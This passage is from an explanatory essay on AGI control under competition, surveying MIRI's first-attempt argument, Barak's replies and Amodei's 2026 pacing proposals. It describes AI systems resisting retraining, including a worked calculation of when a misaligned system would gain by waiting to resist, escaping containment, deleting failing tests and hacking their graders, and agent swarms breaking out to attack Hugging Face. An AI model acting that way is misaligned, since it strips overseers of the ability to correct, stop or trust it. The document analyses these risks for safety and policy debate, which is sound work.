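# Controlling the first artificial general intelligence while rival developers compete

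## What it means to control a new AGI, and who is trying to build one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people can. Several companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build one. The first AGI may be harder to control than its behaviour in tests suggests, and the companies are rivals who have only partly agreed on what safety requires. These problems are worse together, because a developer without rivals could spend years working on control before switching the system on, and if AGI were easy to control, competing developers would risk little more than losing the race.

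### Ability, alignment and control

Writers define AGI differently. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, count any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, even if it is not highly sophisticated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require an AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They also report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Some of that disagreement is surely about what the term means. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but since September 2026 US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

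An AI system can let its users down in two ways, which a taxi ride can illustrate. Suppose two drivers each get a passenger to the station late, one because they didn't know the city and got lost, and the other because they knowingly took a longer route to increase the fare. A better map would solve the lost driver's problem, but it would make the dishonest driver worse, since knowing more streets makes it easier to pick detours that a passenger won't notice.

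A system that gives bad legal advice because it has not learned the law lacks ability, and more training usually helps. A system can also fail because its own aims differ from what its developers and users intend. Alignment is the degree to which the two match.

AI training has a close counterpart to the meter. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers have the system attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want, much as the fare stands in for getting the passenger to the station. Rendall and colleagues write that capable systems often find unintended ways to get the score. They also worry that trainers can see what a system does but mostly not why, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Similarly, a driver who takes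 the direct route may be honest, or may be taking it because he noticed the passenger following the route on a phone.

The control problem is how people can make a system do what they intend, and stop or correct it when it does not, even though it may be more capable than they are. Loss of control is the state in which they can no longer stop or correct it, or can do so only by accepting very large losses. This can happen even if the system has good aims.

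People often raise two objections early in discussions of AGI risk. The first is that a machine would need to be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues reply that a system can pursue complicated strategies whether or not it is conscious, and that the main concern is harm as a by-product, for instance when a system uses up resources that people need. The second objection is that someone could always switch the machine off. They reply that being switched off would thwart almost any aim a superintelligence might have, so it would have reason to prevent this, perhaps by copying itself across the internet or talking people out of it. That reply is persuasive for a superintelligence but much less clear-cut for a system about as capable as skilled people, and much of the argument about the first AGI depends on that difference.

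### Why it matters that the system is new

Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming its abilities line by line. They build a large network of simple calculating units, then adjust its billions of internal numerical settings until its output on a vast body of examples improves. They can roughly predict that more data and computing power will produce a better system, but they cannot list its abilities in advance. They discover these by testing the finished system, and Rendall and colleagues describe the available tests as imprecise and "frequently off target".

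The abilities also arrive unevenly. A system can be far better than most people at programming and still miss something any adult would grasp, so there may be no particular day when everyone agrees that an AGI exists. A single ability, such as breaking into computers, could become dangerous well before the system as a whole meets anyone's definition of AGI. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is that AI need not reach human level, or count as AGI, to threaten human survival. The routes to disaster it lists include developers failing to coordinate, failing to recognise how powerful their system is, and failing to recognise that it is misaligned. Only the first involves rivalry, so a careful company with no rivals could still make the other two mistakes.

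Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its public release and sometimes without one. Staff use the new model to write software, run experiments and check results. An uncontrolled system is a concern here because it may have access to the company's code and computers, and few outsiders could notice if something went wrong. It may also be helping to build its successor. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents play in AI engineering.

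Serious trouble can begin during a test, as it did in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer who wants to be safe therefore needs working controls before release, and before anyone is sure that the system is an AGI. That means paying for precautions on many systems that turn out not to need them, and the expense is a burden for a company with competitors close behind.

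### Where the two worries came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, popularized the phrase "control problem". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) started from the principal–agent problem in economics, which arises whenever one party appoints another to act on its behalf. An AI project has two such problems. The first is that the sponsor has to trust the engineers, which has long-standing remedies such as background checks and outside auditors. The second is that the project has to trust the machine, and Bostrom thought there were no adequate remedies for this yet.

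Bostrom sorted the proposed methods of control into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do. A developer might cut it off from the internet, run it on slow hardware, or install tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity. Motivation selection is meant to shape the system's goals so that it would do no harm even if it could. The more tightly a developer confines a system through capability control, the less useful it becomes, and a completely isolated system would be no use to anybody. Bostrom also held that some method has to be in place before the first system becomes superintelligent. The strictest of the present views rests on this claim.

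Parts of the book have dated. Bostrom wrote before the current generation of AI, and discussed at length how hard it would be to define a word like "harm" in computer code. Today's models learn such words from human writing and use them competently, so the harder question now is whether a system that understands what people mean will act on it. Bostrom also warned that the most powerful kind of tripwire, which would scan a system's reasoning for the intention to deceive, might not work on some neural networks because their inner workings are opaque. He suggested that this could be a reason to avoid building such networks, but almost all the systems the industry has built since are of this kind.

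The worry about rivals is older than the book. Fitzgerald and colleagues trace it back through work by Carl Shulman in 2009 to an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000. Rival projects face a collective action problem, because they would all be better off if each kept a high standard of safety, but each gains by neglecting safety to finish first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first AI. Bostrom added that the fear of being overtaken is enough to cause a race, even without an actual rival. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they believed, wrongly, that Germany was close to having one.

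*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom's 2017 article on whether AI developers should publish their work, describes how competition could discourage developers from making their systems controllable. Suppose that designing and testing a control method takes six months of extra work, which can start only once the rest of the system is running. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to do this, but one in a close race who stops to do it may lose first place to somebody less careful. The same applies to any safeguard that makes a system slower or weaker. If a safe version ran at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the field could choose it.

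Competition can also make a safeguard useless even when it works perfectly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarked that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on after it shuts down.

The 2017 article also separates the control problem from what Bostrom called the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever commands such a system uses it for the common good. Solving the control problem would not solve this one, because a system that reliably does what its owners intend could still do harm if their intentions are bad. For some people, that makes who wins the race the most important question.

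### From dozens of projects to a handful

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has twice counted the projects to build AGI, using only openly published information. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found that 70 projects in 36 countries had been active that year, of which 57 were still active in 2020.

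The four largest projects by staff in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts in Lausanne to model the brain, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had more than a hundred times as many people as the smallest. Most of the 72 projects did no work on safety, and some openly dismissed the subject. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and no sign that a military was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

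The total was never a good guide to how many projects might succeed, and it is even less useful now. Progress since then has come largely from feeding more data and computing power into neural networks, which few organisations can afford. Brain modelling is no longer a competing approach. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin named four top American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The other serious contenders are Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

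The developers describe their goal differently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the most explicit definition. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and AGI is still the stated aim of the company, now called Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" and has compared such a system to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, and it is now the AI division of his rocket company, SpaceX. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the company was working towards "personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable assistant for each individual.

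In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step on the way to superintelligence. The Chinese state may not share these ambitions. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

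With targets this various, two companies could each announce the first AGI and each be right by its own definition.

People hold four main views about what to do. Some think nobody should build an AGI until researchers have solved the control problem, because a failure with the first one may leave no second chance. Others think developers can learn control with each generation of systems, provided they slow down together. A third group believes that somebody will build AGI whatever happens, and that the safest course is for the more responsible company or country to stay ahead. A fourth group doubts that AGI will emerge at a single moment, and expects societies to adapt to AI as it spreads, as they have with other powerful technologies.

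## The view that no one should build it until control is solved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will most likely kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, in 2000, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky made the case to specialists in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, and he and Soares made it to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller.

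Supporters of this view write mostly about superintelligence, but they expect it to follow AGI quickly. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its position, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. But Go has fixed rules and an exact score, and progress in general intellectual work has been slower and patchier. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could therefore be much longer than a year, though it could still be short if the first AGIs take over AI research.

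In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that researchers could solve the control problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that they will get no retries. He does not demand perfect safety, and says he would accept an AGI that performed some enormously valuable task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

### The first-attempt argument

The core of the case has four steps.

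1. Above some level of capability, people could not stop or correct a misaligned system, so nobody could undo a failure there.
2. Researchers have to develop and test their control methods below that level, because a failed test above it would be the very disaster they want to prevent.
3. Conditions above the level differ from conditions below it in ways that could make a working method fail.
4. So the first use of a control method above the level is an untested use, and it has to succeed.

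Yudkowsky gives several examples of systems above the level. One could break out onto the internet and build a more capable successor on hacked computers. Another could manipulate people so well that any conversation with it was dangerous. In his best-known scenario, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines and pays somebody to assemble the first of them. Many readers find this far-fetched, though he offers it only as a minimum of what such a system could do. The argument depends on some route to an irreversible takeover, though not necessarily this one. A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists whether such a takeover would succeed among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

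Testing is restricted because reinforcement learning scores what a system has already done, and developers cannot let a superintelligence seize control, give it a low score and try again.

Most of the disagreement is about how much conditions change once a system is able to take over. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who are considering making their co-worker Bob dictator of their country and first test him as mock dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so the trial is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Likewise, a system that cannot take over has never faced a real choice about whether to do so. Developers could try to trick a system into believing it had that choice, but a system they can fool is less capable than the one they need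 to know about, and its situation is different from that of a system that has built a weapon rather than just been told about one.

None of this shows that the first attempt will fail. In an online discussion of the book, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To conclude that an untested method would probably lead to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that researchers understand AI too poorly for such a method to work. They point out that Newton's laws of motion succeeded in many fields but still fail close to the speed of light. The only early signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A theory's past successes do not show where it will fail, and AI developers do not yet have a theory as good as Newton's.

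Engineers normally deal with poor understanding by learning from failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. It redesigned the spacecraft, and six of its seven later attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded. Investigators treat air crashes the same way. This method works only if people survive to investigate, and Yudkowsky and Soares think no one would survive a failure above the dangerous level.

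Supporters of this view compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot fly the mission beforehand or bring the probe back for repair after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team had used metric units and another had not, a trivial mistake that nobody corrected in time. The comparison fits in these respects, but in others it makes AI look too easy. Physicists know what conditions are like near Mars, a probe cannot detect whether it is being tested, and NASA survived the loss and could send other spacecraft. The comparison may also make AI look too hard, because a probe goes from the laboratory to deep space in one step, while developers release somewhat more capable models every few months and can watch how millions of people use them.

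### Why a system might resist correction

Suppose a company trains a customer-service system, and the system ends up aiming for high ratings from customers. The company notices that it flatters people and decides to retrain it to be frank. Frank answers would earn lower ratings, so one way for the system to get more high ratings is to prevent the retraining. The same reasoning applies to a system that aims to prove theorems or make paper clips, since a system that acquires new aims will do less for its old ones. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping its aims unchanged and acquiring resources.

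This reasoning applies only if the system cares about results beyond its current task, understands that people may retrain it, and has some means of preventing them. A chatbot that aims only to finish its current answer gains nothing from still running tomorrow. But customers want systems that can work on a project for weeks, and developers are training systems to do that.

A system with reason to resist would also have reason to choose when to do so. Let *p* be its chance of success if it resists today, *q* its chance if it waits, and *r* the chance that its developers will retrain it in the meantime. If it cares only about success, waiting is better whenever (1 − *r*) × *q* is greater than *p*. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, *q* is 60 per cent and *r* is 30 per cent. Waiting then gives it a 42 per cent chance of success, compared with 5 per cent for acting now. Until its chances improved, the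 system would behave just as a well-aligned one does. If developers replace their models every few months, however, *r* is close to 1. The system might then act early, because waiting would gain it almost nothing unless it expected its successors to share its aims.

The obvious remedy is to build a system that accepts correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a consistent formal description of an agent that would accept a shutdown but not try to cause one, and did not find it. An agent that values carrying on more than being shut down has a reason to disable its off switch, while one that values being shut down more has a reason to press the switch itself. If designers make the two values exactly equal, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky compares training corrigibility into a capable reasoner to teaching arithmetic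 with one exception, that 222 plus 222 makes 555. What the system learns may hold on the problems used in training, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

One could instead build a system that wants what humanity wants and so would not need correction. Yudkowsky considers this even less feasible on a first attempt, because human values are too complicated.

### Why rivals make it worse

Each project that builds a superintelligence makes its own first attempt at controlling it. If five projects each have an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the probability that all five succeed is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Real projects borrow one another's methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure would be higher. Yudkowsky and Soares would put each project's chance far below 90 per cent, but the number of projects matters even on optimistic assumptions. A project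 that succeeds once must also succeed with its next, more capable model.

The book describes competing companies as climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that stops climbing gives up the money and still dies if another company reaches the top.

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that a careful project could not protect the world simply by building something weak and safe, because a less careful one would soon build something stronger. He expected five other projects to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first. The careful project would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent all the others from being finished. His example was an AGI that destroys every specialised AI chip in the world. He said he did not advocate this and chose it only to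 show how much power the task would take. A system that powerful would itself be above the dangerous level, so its developers would still have to control it successfully on the first attempt.

He also wrote that an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. By 2025 he and Soares were asking governments for something close to that worldwide halt.

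### What they ask for, and who else wants a halt

Semafor noted in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not offer slower development as an option. They want even companies founded for safety to close, including Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever started. They also reject a single international project. It would end the race, but it would still have to succeed on its first attempt, and they doubt that its regulators could tell when a theory of AI was good enough to rely on.

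MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe systems.

The rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 gave MIRI more examples to cite. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. In a memo that autumn, MIRI warned that agents would soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, so that a company or government could no longer count on shutting them down.

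Many people who want a halt do not share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, both signed it. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had already proposed in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that governments treat AGI like an unapproved drug. Companies could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, but an AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk of losing control, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must do for the risk of failure. Tegmark expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, because both sides would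 lose if either finished what he calls a suicide race.

Other campaigns target the companies more directly. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, partly out of concern about jobs and concentrated wealth. In November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

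Supporters of a halt disagree about whether one company should stop before the others do. In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander, who favours a global pause, criticised campaigners who concentrate on persuading companies to stop unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a version less harmful to the company, which would suspend its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The first-attempt argument implies that one company's pause is useful mainly if it leads others to pause, since any rival could still make the fatal attempt.

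Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the 2025 statement for a different reason. He argued that any concrete policy to carry it out would be far less attractive than the statement itself, because some global authority would need the power to stop everyone. Mowshowitz replied in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball offered no real third option, and that building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible is not an attractive policy either. Both points seem right. A halt strong enough to satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares would have to bind every government able to build such a system, and the power to enforce it would create its own dangers.

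### Replies to the argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mistake a long, gradual transition for a sudden one. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak (2025) argues that different abilities will pass the human level at different times, and that people will meanwhile be using AI to strengthen their own defences. He had earlier predicted, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, that there would be no distinct "AGI moment". In this version of the story, Bob, who stands for AI, starts as an intern, gets a junior job and then a senior one, and becomes the real mayor of a town before anyone considers him for dictator. A series of Bobs, imperfect at everything else, would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage.

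A commenter under Barak's post, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that even if the change is gradual, a method that worked where people survive its failures will eventually have to work where they do not. Another participant gave an example of how a smooth rise in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example, a system's chance of taking over grows by one percentage point a day, and the system will try once it believes the chance has reached 23 per cent. It does nothing for 22 days, then makes a full attempt on the 23rd. If its developers could fool it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when they would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping it.

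Small steps between models weaken the case for a halt, though they don't refute the four-step argument. A method that has worked on ten successive models is more likely to work on the eleventh than one that has worked only on much weaker systems. How much more likely depends on how far apart the models are. Barak doubts that AI research by AI systems will cause a sudden leap, and offers an example in which one model takes eight months to train, the next four, the next two, and so on. But all the later generations together would then take only another eight months, which leaves little time to learn from each one's failures.

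Barak's other main point is that failures will give warning. Many copies of systems from several companies will be in use, so if some develop covert aims, at least a few should get caught. This depends largely on whether systems become able to take over before they can reliably hide their intentions. If they do, there would probably be clumsy takeover attempts for researchers to study. If they learn to hide first, researchers could catch and examine only the less capable schemers, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the more capable ones.

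Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out warnings, but they doubt that people would use them well. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), they complain that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. They add that any disaster people survived would probably come from a fairly weak system, and that companies might conclude they needed a smarter one. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent, because it did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak as its cause.

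The events of 2026 support each side in part. Agents broke out and attacked another company well before they could have taken over anything, much as Barak predicted. The reaction was also stronger than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in response to earlier signs. MIRI itself mentions calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. These calls suggest that people noticed, but they do not show that developers now know how to prevent a more serious case.

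Good aims may also carry over to new conditions better than Yudkowsky fears. Barak points out that developers shape their models closely enough for hundreds of millions of people to find them useful, and he thinks developers have more control over a model than parents have over a child. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that abilities carry over more readily than aims. Failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects an aim that matches the developers' intentions in every case they have tried and departs from them elsewhere. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough.

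Human evolution is a single case, and the comparison with AI training is loose. Developers choose their training data and have begun to examine what happens inside their models, and natural selection had no equivalent of either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also objected that trained models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, rather than a single goal that they pursue without limit. Yudkowsky answers that the number of aims is irrelevant, since a system with a hundred aims has the same reasons to gather resources as a system with one. This works if every aim is something to get more of, but it is less convincing if some are restraints, such as a settled unwillingness to deceive people. Nobody has shown, however, that such restraints would survive in a much more capable system.

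Barak finds the position "anti empirical", because Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss any success with today's systems by saying those systems are too weak to pose the danger the two fear. They do say that a strong theory of the system would count, because they think engineers who succeed at the first attempt have such a theory of what they are building. For AI, the theory would have to predict how a system's thinking will change as it becomes more capable, and in their view a longer record of good behaviour would not be a substitute.

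## The view that control can be learned step by step if developers slow down together

Many people who build the most capable AI models expect to learn how to control them through practice. Few claim to have the kind of theory that Yudkowsky and Soares demand, but they think developers can manage without it if they study each model carefully before building a slightly stronger one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this view, and OpenAI's leaders hold something close to it. In 2026 they added the condition that the companies with the most capable models should slow down together, because their models had begun to improve faster than people could study them.

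### How learning by steps works

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and finds that it sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Staff trace the habit to some training exercises that gave full marks whenever no test failed. They repair the exercises, check that the habit is gone, and look for similar faults before they train the next model. The mistake delays them by a few weeks, but it could have done far more harm in a stronger model that controlled something important.

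Developers seem to have learned such a lesson in 2026. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's models practise in thousands of simulated tasks called environments. The company has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that such study has only recently become worthwhile. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless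 gold mine of insight" into how to build AI and what can go wrong. He thinks that if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use it to reduce the risk greatly.

A sceptic could apply the bacteria comparison to today's models. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach anyone about those of 2026, today's may be too simple to teach anyone about an AGI. Amodei's argument therefore depends on today's models showing, in a milder form, the main faults that an AGI would have. The attack on Hugging Face supports his case, since the agents coordinated and broke into other people's computers, which is much of what people fear from a stronger system. But some faults may still appear only in later systems.

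The models can also do some of the safety research. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out this plan for OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer. The company wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer". If this works, safety research will speed up along with everything else. The plan requires people to be able to check the results, because a model with a hidden fault might miss the same fault in its successor, or conceal it.

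This approach can work only if no model is so much stronger than the last that earlier lessons stop applying, and if developers have enough time between models to find the lessons and act on them. Faster AI research threatens both conditions. For example, a developer might finish a model every four months and need three months to study each one, with one of those three months spent on work that AI can't speed up, such as outside review and argument among the staff. If AI doubles the speed of the other work, a new model arrives every two months and each study takes two months, so the developer just keeps up. If AI quadruples the speed, a model arrives every month but each study still takes about six weeks, so the developer falls another two weeks behind with every model. These numbers are invented, but if each study requires any fixed amount of human work, the developer will fall behind once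 everything else is fast enough.

### Why the companies began asking for a slower pace

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that studying alignment could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves. Seven months later, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

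*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They warn that AI research may soon become automated, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

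This is a request for mechanisms to slow development, and it leaves open when to use them, which may be why so many people could sign. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some wanted more than the statement contains. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence cautioned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

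Amodei's essay of 12 September went further by asking for the slowdown itself. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which he says has started across the industry. Three days earlier, Lehane had written that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening, but the two mostly differ over the term. Lehane reserves it for systems that develop one generation after another by themselves, and he agrees that AI is accelerating parts of the research. By then, agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days.

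His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries about a swarm of agents that is more capable and no better aligned. He thinks that between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic and other companies had had similar but less serious incidents, so he wants every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

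The forecast is his personal judgement, not a projection from a measured trend. It is easier to accept the more modest point behind it, that if capability is growing quickly and alignment is not, the next failure of the same kind will probably do more harm.

### Amodei's three steps, and who agreed to them

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

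The first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, for example from the evaluation group METR, with the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

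In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

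Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), though *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Hassabis as more cautious. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells many of the chips AI depends on, had publicly opposed slowing down.

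In these replies, Altman promised only one specific thing and Musk promised nothing. President Trump then rejected the idea, saying that it would give China an advantage and calling its premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. Trump's hostility was a serious obstacle because only the first of Amodei's steps can go ahead without governments. The White House moved partway towards Amodei's position that autumn, with an accord that recommended similar steps to the industry and a hotline to China for reporting incidents.

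### From an essay to a draft law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises its five principles in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

1. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
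2. The government or licensed outside testers would test the models, and could block both releases and training inside the company.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Above certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

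The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days between rounds. However good AI became at research, this would limit a company to about four to six rounds a year, or fewer counting training time. But the wait doesn't limit the size of each step. A company could spend its 60 days preparing an enormous leap, so the scheme also needs the thresholds in the fifth principle.

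Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This wait alone would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. But safety and security staff may use the model during the wait, which gives them two weeks with the best available tool before capabilities researchers can use it.

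According to Parekh, Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better automatic filters against misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

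Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He believes the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

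### What OpenAI would measure

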